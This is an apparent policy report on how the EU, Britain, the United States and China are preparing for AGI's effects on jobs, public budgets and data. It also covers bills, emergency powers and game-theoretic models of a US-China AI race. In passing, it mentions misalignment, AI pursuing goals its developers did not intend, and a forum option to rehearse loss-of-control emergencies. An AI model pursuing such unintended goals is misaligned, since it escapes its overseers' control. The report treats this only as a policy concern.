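The proposed report is modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Negele and colleagues want a lead author with similar political standing and strong technical credibility. This person would report directly to the Commission's president and be free to reach unwelcome conclusions. A small team would include AI researchers, economists, lawyers and security experts, some paid several times the normal EU salary. The lead author would present the report to the heads of government at a dedicated event.

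The report would address three questions. Negele and colleagues set out options for each without choosing between them:

- *How can Europe benefit economically and stay sovereign?* It could insist on European control of military systems and critical infrastructure, and buy AI for less sensitive uses from abroad. It could build its own leading models through national champions, work with countries such as Canada and Japan, or seek a place in an American project.
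- *How can institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?* Governments could set up units to track AI, allow faster decisions once AI passes a set capability or disrupts the labour market, and find new ways to tax and distribute income.
- *How can Europe support stability and shared prosperity abroad?* The options range from leaving AI to the market to a global pause beyond agreed danger levels.

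The second question matters most for jobs and public budgets, but it gets little detail. Negele and colleagues ask what happens if revenue from labour taxes falls, how to support displaced workers, and how to protect democracy if citizens' work loses its value, but they devote far more space to chips, data centres and bargaining power. If an official report kept the same balance, Europe could end up with a plan for buying computers but no plan for paying pensions.

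### Which powers belong to the Union

The EU's 27 members share a market and competition law but control most of their own taxation and social policy. An official report would therefore have to specify who should do what, and Negele and colleagues want it to name who is responsible for each action and set a timetable for it.

| Measure | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Rules for AI products and the single market | The Union, by qualified majority |
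| Mergers, cartels and limits on state subsidies | The European Commission |
| Interest rates in the euro area | The European Central Bank |
| Common rules on VAT or company tax | All 27 governments, unanimously |
| The Union's seven-year budget | All 27 governments, with the European Parliament's consent |
| Income tax, pensions and unemployment benefits | Each member |
| Retraining and job centres | Each member, with some Union money |
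| Defence and intelligence | Each member |
| Export controls | Mainly each member, within common rules |

A qualified majority normally needs 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. About 80% of EU laws pass this way. Unanimity is far harder to reach. If each government had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, all 27 would accept it only a quarter of the time. Real governments do better by trading concessions, but this lets a reluctant government demand something in return for its vote. Hungary held up the EU's version of the 15% minimum tax for about six months in 2022, while it was also in dispute with the Commission over EU funds.

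The national powers matter most if wages collapse. Any member could introduce a negative income tax or wage insurance without asking the others, but it can't easily recover revenue that moves elsewhere in the single market on its own. In the earlier example of an insurer that replaces staff earning 100 with foreign AI, the government collects 21 less in tax. Suppose the insurer is French and buys the AI from an American company's Irish subsidiary, which makes a profit of 30 on the sale. At a 15% rate, Ireland collects 4.5. An EU rule that moved this tax to France would need Ireland's vote and would cover only about a fifth of France's loss.

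The EU's annual budget, about 1% of members' combined income, would not fill the gap. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, compensating American cognitive workers would cost about 9% of GDP. The EU already has a fund for workers who lose their jobs in large restructurings, including those caused by automation, but it can spend only about €35 million a year, enough to give 7,000 people €5,000 each.

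The Union can borrow more in an emergency. During the pandemic it lent about €98 billion to 19 members to help keep workers on company payrolls. Loans suit a temporary shock because members can repay them when jobs return. If the jobs never came back, the hardest-hit countries would need transfers, which are much more controversial.

The case for joint action depends on the policy as well as the size of the shock. A shared testing institute would be worth having even if AI raises productivity by only 1% over five years, as the IMF expects, while permanent transfers between member countries would make sense only if AI did far more damage in some of them than in others.

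Success in Europe also wouldn't show that rival powers could do the same, because EU members already have common courts and decades of practice at bargaining. Failure would be ambiguous too, because three or four willing governments outside the EU might reach a tax agreement that 27 members with vetoes could not.

### What ministers have done since

EU finance ministers held a three-hour session on AI in Dublin on 19 September 2026. The meeting was informal, and such meetings don't pass laws. Its *Annotated Agenda* (2026) scheduled a presentation by the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, followed by discussion in small groups. The IMF lists her remarks as "Europe and the Global AI Race".

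The IMF's discussion paper for the session, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy*, is more cautious about AI's effects than Negele and colleagues but supports some of the same joint action. About 60% of workers in advanced European economies have jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 45% in emerging Europe. In about half of the exposed jobs, AI is more likely to help workers than replace them. The paper leaves training, unemployment insurance and income support largely to national policy, but recommends making it easier for workers to move between countries. It also recommends that governments correct tax rules that favour labour-saving equipment.

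The paper's most practical case for cooperation concerns electricity. Data centres cluster around cities such as Frankfurt and Dublin, often far from the cheapest wind and solar power. Better connections between national grids would bring cheap power to the data centres and limit the rise in prices. These connections would be worth building even without AGI, so governments can support them without agreeing on a forecast.

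Georgieva sounded more alarmed three weeks later, at the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok. She called AI's effect on jobs and taxes a "slow-moving tsunami" and warned that it could shift the economy from labour towards capital, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026).

Eurogroup president Pierrakakis made the most useful proposal for public budgets in a speech at London Business School on 1 December. He said finance ministries should include alternative AI scenarios in their medium-term plans, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* (2026). He expects "mass transition" between jobs rather than mass unemployment. EU countries already send the Commission budget plans covering four or five years, so the Commission could ask all 27 to test their plans against the same fall in wages. That would cost little and would show which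 countries need help most. For now, including AI scenarios is only his recommendation, and the Eurogroup covers only the euro countries.

The Commission has put more effort into building and adopting AI. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, but only about €7 billion of that was new public money. Five planned "gigafactories" would hold a total of around 500,000 advanced chips, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. A larger programme might narrow the gap in computing power, but it would not by itself help workers who lose their jobs.

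### Would another report help?

Draghi's report is an awkward precedent because the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations (11%) a year after publication. Negele and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an AGI report is still needed because a mistake would be expensive, AGI affects too many policy areas for separate plans, and technical details could change which policy is best. They also think Draghi's report changed how governments discuss competitiveness, even where governments ignored its advice.

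The case for six months of study before acting is convincing for large, irreversible decisions, because the delay does less harm than spending €100 billion on the wrong data centres. It is less convincing for staffing the AI Office or testing budget plans, which governments could start immediately. The larger delay would probably come after the report. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. On the same timetable, a law proposed in mid-2027 would pass in late 2030, which is soon enough if AGI arrives in 2035 but too late if it arrives in 2028.

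Another objection is that sovereignty costs too much. Negele and colleagues agree that complete self-sufficiency would take enormous, risky investment and might leave Europe with worse technology, so they would reserve full control for the most sensitive uses. The IMF's paper adds a reason for some public spending. If a supplier cut off access, a European alternative would help everyone, but no single firm has enough reason to pay for it.

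How much governments should pay to prevent a cut-off depends on its likelihood and cost. EU output is about €18 trillion a year. If there were a 2% chance each year of a cut-off that cost 2% of output, the expected loss would be about €7 billion a year, so spending €50 billion a year to prevent it would be wasteful. If Europe depended on AGI for much of its output and a cut-off cost 20%, the expected loss at the same probability would be €72 billion a year, and the same spending could be justified.

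Many officials would rather focus on adoption. The head of the OECD said Europe could not afford to miss the AI transformation and saw a "fiscal dividend" within reach, according to Euronews' *OECD chief* (2026). Pierrakakis also wants an explicit adoption strategy. Negele and colleagues cite research by Jeffrey Ding showing that spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it, but they argue that Europe could adopt AI well and still depend on foreign models and computing power.

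That dependence matters less while firms can switch between suppliers or use open models. But fast adopters may also see layoffs first, and the 2024 figures suggest Denmark would probably see them before Romania. If the Danish government shared monthly data on which jobs were disappearing and which benefits were reaching people, Romania could prepare using evidence from Denmark's labour market.

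## How Britain, the United States and China are preparing

Denmark can share monthly figures on disappearing jobs only if it collects them, and few governments yet collect such figures. Britain has founded an institute to study AI's economic effects. Members of the US Congress have drafted bills that would do something similar, and China has set targets for how widely people should use AI. Most of this work prepares for wider use of AI like today's. The American body legally required to study AGI is a Pentagon committee whose remit is defence.

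### Britain's AI Economics Institute

On 8 June 2026 the British government announced the AI Economics Institute, a joint research body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the world. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the IMF. A director and a chief economist will run a team of civil servants and outside specialists, on the model of Britain's AI Security Institute. The new institute has absorbed the science department's Future of Work Unit, including its research programme and its contacts with trade unions. The founding documents give no budget or headcount.

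The institute will collect evidence and build models, but it has no power to set policy. Its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), promises dashboards that show every department how AI is spreading and whom it affects. The research questions include how AI divides income between workers and owners of capital, and what different paths for AI would mean for prices and public finances. The prospectus also notes that results depend heavily on untested assumptions, such as how easily one task can replace another. The outcomes in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios depend on that same assumption. Because the Treasury co-owns the institute, its findings should at least reach the people who write the budget.

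Neither document mentions AGI. The economists' remit covers a wide range of outcomes, so they could still model a future in which AI does most office work, but nothing requires them to. Ministers are focusing mainly on adoption. The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, according to *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package*, an analysis by the trade association techUK. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a separate taskforce under the Prime Minister to promote growth and transform public services.

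Johnson told the South China Morning Post that AI will probably replace many people who do routine tasks, including early-career office workers (Wong, 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*). If the institute's data confirmed this, ministers would be in the awkward position of urging employers to adopt AI faster while their own researchers were finding job losses. The institute has promised to publish only "selected analysis", so outsiders may not see the least welcome findings.

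### What the institute could measure

More than 20 large companies, among them BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work under the UK government's voluntary *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026). Britain has about 8,000 businesses with 250 or more employees, so the volunteers are a tiny sample. They are probably also unrepresentative, because an insurer that plans to dismiss half its claims staff, for example, has little reason to sign up.

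Better sources exist, but each shows only part of what happens. British tax records cover about 30 million employees every month but don't record what job each person does. They would show that an insurer in Leeds employs 300 fewer people, but not whether those people handled claims or cleaned the building. LinkedIn, which already shares data with the Future of Work Unit, has data on job titles, but few cleaners use it. An AI company might know that the insurer processed 40,000 claims with its model in March, but not who lost a job.

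Linking the three would come close to showing which tasks AI takes over and what happens to the workers. The prospectus lists links between public and private data as a priority. So far the institute has agreed only to "explore" what the tax authority and the statistics office can provide. In a joint statement, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft promised insights about how people use AI, but they did not commit to hand over any particular dataset. A working group with the four companies was due by the end of June.

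If voluntary sharing fails, Britain's Office for National Statistics could ask every big employer the same few questions about AI, because it already has a legal power to require data from larger companies for its statistics. This would take longer to arrange than an agreement with 20 volunteers, but the results would be much harder to misread.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Four days before the British announcement, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in the House of Representatives. It is a discussion draft, which the sponsors circulated for comment before introducing a bill, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Most of the public argument has been about safety rules and a three-year ban on state laws that regulate the development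 of AI models. But a long section concerns jobs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would create:

- An AI Workforce Research Hub, led by the Department of Labor, to analyse AI's effects regularly and plan for different scenarios.
- Posts for up to 20 AI experts in the department.
- Questions about AI in the main federal surveys of workers and businesses, within a year.
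- A pilot that tracks how people move from job to job in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI.
- A prize for tests that measure which tasks and occupations AI can automate.
- A public report on the legal powers the government already has to deal with job losses from technology, and on where they fall short.

The report on legal powers may be the cheapest item. It would settle a question in advance that players in a crisis game can't answer in two hours. The summary gives no budget for the labour hub, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

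The most original proposal is a set of forecasts that anyone can check. Each year the Labor Department would predict employment in the 15 or more chosen occupations two, four and eight years ahead. It would give each prediction as a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and keep a public archive of how accurate the forecasts were. If the ranges are well calibrated, the true figure should fall inside them about 60% of the time, or nine times in 15. A well-calibrated forecaster would have only about a 1% chance of getting four or fewer right out of 15, assuming the misses were independent.

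The misses would probably be correlated, because a sudden improvement in AI could push all 15 occupations below their forecast ranges at once. It would therefore take several years to tell a poor forecaster from an unlucky one. A two-year forecast published in 2028 can't be scored until 2030. Because of these delays, the archive would be of little help if AGI arrives in three years, though it would be very useful if AGI takes 20.

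### Layoff notices and help for displaced workers

American employers with 100 or more workers must already give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Under the draft, if AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff, they would also have to say so in the notice, describe the AI and estimate what share of the job losses it caused. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips, adds that the draft would protect employers whose good-faith estimates proved wrong.

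These notices would miss much of AI's effect on jobs. A company that cuts 400 of the 3,000 people at one site normally owes no federal notice, because a cut of fewer than 500 counts only if it affects at least a third of the site. A company that stops replacing clerks who leave owes no notice either, and neither does a start-up that never hires any. An employer also has to decide what "caused" means. If sales have fallen by a fifth and the remaining clerks now use AI, either could explain the layoffs, and the good-faith rule gives the employer plenty of room to choose.

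Under the draft, the Labor Department would report within twelve months on how a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" for workers might work, drawing on the existing programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. That programme is an awkward model because Congress let its authority lapse in July 2022, and it has accepted no new groups of workers since. It also required workers to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Showing that AI was the cause would be harder, and a negative income tax would not require such proof.

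The timetable is the larger weakness. If the act became law in mid-2027, the study would arrive in mid-2028, and Congress would then need to pass another law to pay anyone. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI able to automate all white-collar work could well exist before the study is finished. If AGI is decades away, taking a year to choose the right design makes sense.

Even the first step looks uncertain. Fisher Phillips reported early support from Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson, but predicted in June that the draft was unlikely to advance before the August recess. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the challenge, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.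 A stand-alone House bill introduced in July includes the draft's provisions for audits and transparency reports for AI developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), so the safety provisions could pass while the labour provisions are delayed.

### Other bills, and what they leave out

The labour provisions also exist in pieces, spread across separate bills. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six in the year to mid-March 2026, devoted almost entirely to better data and training. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, has the same research hub as the draft act and a similar group of 20 experts, FedScoop reported. The bill's text (Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*) also covers secure access for researchers to individual records. Without those records, they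 would struggle to follow a displaced accountant from one job to the next.

Three other bills concern data:

- One Senate bill would make listed companies and federal agencies report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled (Congress Docket's *A bill to require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts*).
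- The Workforce Transparency Act would give the Labor Department and the statistical agencies 180 days to set up a process for combining workforce data, according to FedScoop.
- The AWARE Act, a House bill, would make the Bureau of Labor Statistics compile figures on AI adoption, according to Traders Union.

The first of these looks the most useful, because a gradual loss of jobs would show up earliest in unfilled posts. But it leaves out private companies, which include many large employers. The experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) think the biggest change may be in what people do at work, rather than mass unemployment. If they are right, a count of layoffs would miss most of the change, and the survey questions in the draft act would matter more.

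GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or that pilots and grants could grow fast enough in a severe disruption. It wants Congress to strengthen unemployment insurance and plan for a drastic change in the labour market. Douglas Elmendorf, who ran the Congressional Budget Office from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square he had seen no sign that Congress was grappling with how AI would affect federal taxes and spending. He, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner have modelled four scenarios for the federal budget, the worst of which involves large and permanent job losses. Congress could ask its own budget office to model such scenarios every year, without creating a new institute.

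### Who in Washington studies AGI

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether rivals are pursuing it, and write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" it. The co-chairs are the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the second-ranking officer in the armed forces, and the committee must meet at least every three months. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part will be public. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

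All the members the law lists come from the defence establishment, and the closest to an economist is the Pentagon's chief financial officer. Still, the committee's forecasts could be useful to the Treasury and the Labor Department, which have no comparable duty. If the Pentagon concluded that AGI was likely by 2030, the Labor Department would have good reason to reconsider its projection of steady growth in accounting jobs.

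The same concern with security ran through the congressional forum that the Federation of American Scientists held in September 2025 with about 80 participants. Its funder was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The federation drew up six options afterwards:

- Define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and agree on warning signs.
- Build the government's own capacity to test AI systems.
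- Rehearse emergencies, including misuse and loss of control.
- Set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents.
- Create a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.
- Work more closely with allies, especially those that supply chips.

None of the six deals with jobs or public budgets, but most would be easy to adapt. One warning sign could be a model passing a bookkeeping test, and the hub could include someone from the Treasury. The participants considered such steps worthwhile whenever AGI arrives, and that argument is at least as strong for economic data as for counterterrorism. They were much less enthusiastic about a government "Manhattan Project" to build AGI, because private companies do most of the research and much of it is open.

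### Emergency powers

In June 2026 the US government showed that it can act very quickly on AI when it sees a security threat. The Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. It also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That same month President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

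Neither power fits an economic emergency well. Export controls are justified by national security and foreign policy, and a model that is only excellent at accounting doesn't threaten either in the usual sense. Blocking it would also deny its benefits to the rest of the economy. The 30 days of early access are more promising. If the Labor Department used them to run the kind of automation tests that the draft act would fund, it would learn what a model can do a month before employers did. That would give it enough time to warn state unemployment offices, though not to design a benefit.

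Britain's general emergency law lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. These lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, so they suit short emergencies such as floods better than a permanent loss of office jobs. The furlough scheme of 2020 is a more relevant precedent. The government announced it on 20 March and opened it to claims a month later, paying 80% of wages up to £2,500 a month through employers' payrolls. The government could probably run such a scheme again, but furlough keeps people employed on the assumption that their jobs will come back.

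### A developer's plan for the government

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks all of this is too slow. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within the years Congress may need to pass a law. He expects AI that powerful in a year or two if current trends in computing power hold. Until recently, he writes, companies like his asked for disclosure rules, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on workers because nothing stronger seemed possible.

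Amodei now wants AI regulation to be closer to aviation safety regulation. Developers would have to have their most advanced models tested and audited, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic published a bill on testing and a policy framework for job displacement with the essay, and said it would spend substantial money supporting them. The essay lists tax and the wider economy among five policy areas that need rethinking, and he has elsewhere backed wage insurance.

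People often suspect that big companies favour such rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. If testing a model cost $20 million, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. The draft Great American AI Act partly addresses this by requiring audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom the same test would cost at most 4% of revenue. Amodei's proposal would also constrain Anthropic, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

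AI companies' influence over the evidence is the more serious worry. British ministers used to say that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In November 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that the figure came from a report Google had commissioned, and the government now expects £120 billion (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). Budgets based on the earlier figure would have assumed more than three times the gain the government now expects.

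The United States has a similar problem with its advisers. The economist Charles Jones, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma lead the Federal Reserve's new advisory group on productivity and jobs. Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at the Anthropic Institute, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force*, an announcement by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. All three know the subject well, but none of them represents call-centre workers or state unemployment offices. People who expect AI to be extraordinary may also give less thought to so-so automation.

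Shutting developers out would be foolish, since they see what their models can do months before anyone else. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed July's call for urgent economic policies (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact*). But governments also need their own data to check the companies' claims. The current US administration seems more inclined to rely on partnership. When the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On jobs, the administration's March legislative framework promises an "AI-ready workforce" (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*),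 which focuses more on preparing workers to use AI than on preparing for AI to replace them.

### China's AI Plus programme

China's State Council, its cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The programme aims for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is unclear what would count as adoption. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning ministry, coordinates the work.

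Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' forum thought AGI played a smaller part in Chinese strategy than in Silicon Valley's. They warned that China might gain more from cheap, good-enough AI in every factory and clinic than a rival would from the best model. They also saw signs of growing concern about advanced AI among senior Chinese officials. The Communist Party's Politburo had called for attention to AGI and its risks as early as April 2023. A month later, Beijing's city government published measures to promote AGI, which focused on building the technology and had little to do with its effect on wages.

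The Party's October 2025 guidance for the 2026–2030 five-year plan calls for carrying out AI Plus in full and improving laws on AI, but does not mention general AI. It also asks for better monitoring and early warning of threats to employment, including those from new technology. The AI Plus document tells officials to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation towards uses that create them. The employment ministry can build on these instructions, but they do not themselves fund a response to job losses.

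Local officials in China could find it hard to reconcile the goals for AI adoption and employment. The national government aims for more than 12 million new urban jobs a year and an urban unemployment rate of around 5.5%. A mayor who pushes banks and call centres to adopt AI may meet the adoption target but miss both employment targets.

Chinese law gives some workers more protection than American law does. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company had automated its collection of map data and dismissed a man who did that work. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an unforeseeable change in circumstances. Such rulings slow layoffs, but they can't make a company replace workers who leave. Income support is weaker than this protection against dismissal. Unemployment insurance covers about 250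 million people, roughly a third of the workforce, and usually pays less than the local minimum wage.

### Which functions each country has

The table separates what exists from what governments or legislators have only proposed.

| | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring effects | New institute, partly reliant on voluntary data | Census surveys of AI use; research hub proposed | AI Plus calls for assessments of job risks |
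| Forecasting | Economic scenarios in the institute's remit | Pentagon committee on AGI; public job forecasts proposed | Party guidance calls for early warning on jobs |
| Income support | Universal Credit; no scheme specific to AI | Unemployment insurance; study of AI assistance proposed | Unemployment insurance for about a third of workers |
| Emergency powers | General emergency law; furlough as a precedent | Export controls on models; no power specific to job loss | Security review before public release of AI services |
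| Foreign coordination | Institute to work with international organisations | Standards coalitions proposed, with China normally excluded | International cooperation is one strand of AI Plus |

All three governments are trying to measure AI's effects, but their numbers may not be comparable, because the same change could be counted differently in each country or missed entirely. If an insurer replaced 300 clerks with AI in each country, the British government would learn the reason only if the insurer had agreed to share its data. Under the draft American act, a notice would mention AI only if the 300 made up at least a third of the site's workers. In China, the insurer might avoid dismissals and leave posts empty as people retired, leaving no layoffs to count.

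If the three governments counted jobs in the same occupations, regardless of why each job was lost, much of the difference would disappear. The International Labour Organization maintains a standard list of occupations, and statisticians can convert national categories to it. The governments could pick 15 occupations from that list and publish employment in each every quarter, without agreeing on what AGI is or when it will arrive.

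## Whether rival states have reason to cooperate

The United States and China would lose very little by publishing comparable job counts. Agreeing to hold back the AI that threatens those jobs would be much harder, because each government fears that the other would cheat and pull ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that fear rules out cooperation.

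In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, gives the example of two countries that can each build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that has the weapons alone takes 2 from the other, so it gains 1 overall and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Both will build, because a country that builds gains 1 instead of nothing if its rival doesn't build, and loses 1 instead of 2 if its rival does. This outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. The post argues that the AI race has a different structure.

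### RAND's sequence of games

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and adds complications one at a time. In the first game, the two countries choose once between cooperating and sabotaging each other. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both choose it.

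Root then adds three features that each make the rivalry worse. The first is "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. With these in play, a state that falls behind risks its security as well as some growth. The second is repeated play. The third is the option of a preemptive strike, which a state might choose if it expected to be too weak to fight later.

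Only the last addition favors cooperation. Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries: misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others, and misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. These could create the conditions for cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Competing normally makes sense for a state because it gets the benefit while its rival suffers the harm. When the danger is shared, the state that races also suffers some of the harm, and if that harm exceeds its gain, even a selfish government should hold back.

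In Root's first game, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation already produces the most growth. This result is evidence against the hope that economic gains will bring rivals together.

### A worked example

The following game is an invented illustration, simpler than Root's. Two states can each coordinate or race to develop advanced AI, which is worth *V* in total. They split *V* equally if both coordinate or both race. If only one races, it gets 80% and the other gets 20%. Each state that races also adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which each state would lose *L*. The table shows each state's expected share of *V* minus its expected loss.

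| | Both coordinate | Racing alone | Coordinating while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 100, *L* = 1,000 | 50 | 30 | −30 | −50 |
| *V* = 100, *L* = 400 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| *V* = 200, *L* = 1,000 | 100 | 110 | −10 | 0 |

In the first row, coordinating is the better choice whatever the other state does, because 50 is more than 30 and −30 is more than −50. In the second row, the disaster is less severe, so racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, and both states end up with 10 instead of the 50 they could have had. In the third row, the disaster is as severe as in the first, but the prize is twice as large. Racing is again the better choice, and both states end up with 0.

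Racing always increases a state's gain by 30% of the prize (*V*) and its loss by 5% of the possible loss (*L*), so a state does better by racing whenever *V* is more than a sixth of *L*. A binding agreement would add nothing in the first row, where both states coordinate anyway, but in the third row it would make each state better off by 100. A larger economic prize therefore increases both the motive to race and the value of a joint plan.

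A forecast of enormous growth is a reason to want an agreement, but also to doubt that it would last. Once both states are racing, the agreement stays worth 100 to each however large the prize becomes, while the gain from breaking it keeps rising. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI adds about twenty times as much to GDP as in the modest one. If the prize grew that much, the feared loss would also have to be twenty times as large to keep both states from racing.

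### How much trust each side needs

In the worked game, each state's best choice never depends on what it expects of the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a case in which it can. In their RAND model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI first. A country that accelerates is more likely to be the one, but a single accelerating country is enough to bring the whole shared danger. If the rival is cautious, accelerating pays when

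*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

where *A* is the value of being first, *B* is the value of being second, *x* is a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one, and *c* is the shared cost. For example, suppose being first is worth 60 more than being second, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The gain from accelerating is then 12. If the shared cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

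If the shared cost is 20, the two countries are in a *coordination game*, which has two equilibria. Each country prefers to be cautious if the other is, and to accelerate if the other does, because the danger then exists anyway and caution would only reduce its chance of being first. A country should be cautious only if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will be too. If the shared cost were 40, this threshold would fall to 30%. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that this confidence doesn't depend on goodwill.

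Others are more optimistic. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats the race as a coordination game, in which each country does best if neither races. The paper reaches this ranking by raising the value of neither country racing from 3 to 5, based on the judgment that cooperation and deterrence both limit the dangers. A government that didn't share this judgment could use the same method to justify racing.

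### What would make an agreement hold

*Verification* can remove the temptation to cheat even when it is far from perfect. In the third row of the worked game, a state that secretly races expects 110 instead of 100. If the other state may find out early enough to catch up, which would leave both with nothing, cheating no longer has an advantage once the chance of early detection exceeds about 9%. Larger prizes require better inspection. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 200, the chance of detection would have to exceed 71%.

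*Repeated dealings* also help, because a state that cheats today can lose the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. This reasoning is harder to apply to AGI, since the game may end once one country develops it. Abraham and colleagues therefore model a series of rounds in which AGI might arrive at any point and both countries accelerate permanently after either cheats. A country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If there is a 25% chance of that, the gain of 12 in the earlier example shrinks to an expected 3, well below the shared cost of 10. Leaving aside any profits made along the way, cheating becomes worthwhile again only if the chance exceeds about 83%.

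Cooperation is most fragile when both sides think AGI is close, which is also when they would most want to cooperate. It can also break down if both know in advance which round of the rivalry will be the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to in the one before, and so on back to the start. Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse, possibly because a country that loses one round starts the next one weaker.

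*Side payments* could compensate a state for what it gives up by holding back. In the third row, each state could promise to pay the other 11 if the other coordinates. If both coordinate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 100. A state that raced alone would have to pay 11 out of its 110, leaving 99, so it would do better to coordinate. However, it would have to pay after it had won. To address this, the states could deposit the money with a third party beforehand, or the leading state could compensate its rival in instalments by giving it access to some of its AI.

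*Gains that spread to latecomers* weaken the motive to race, even without an agreement. If a lone racer in the third row took only 60% of the prize and left 40%, it would get 70, less than the 100 it gets by coordinating. Coordinating would also be the better response to a rival that raced. This split may be more realistic than one in which the winner takes almost everything, since the best openly released models are only months behind the leaders. Abraham and colleagues even accept that coming second could be better than coming first, which would change the game completely.

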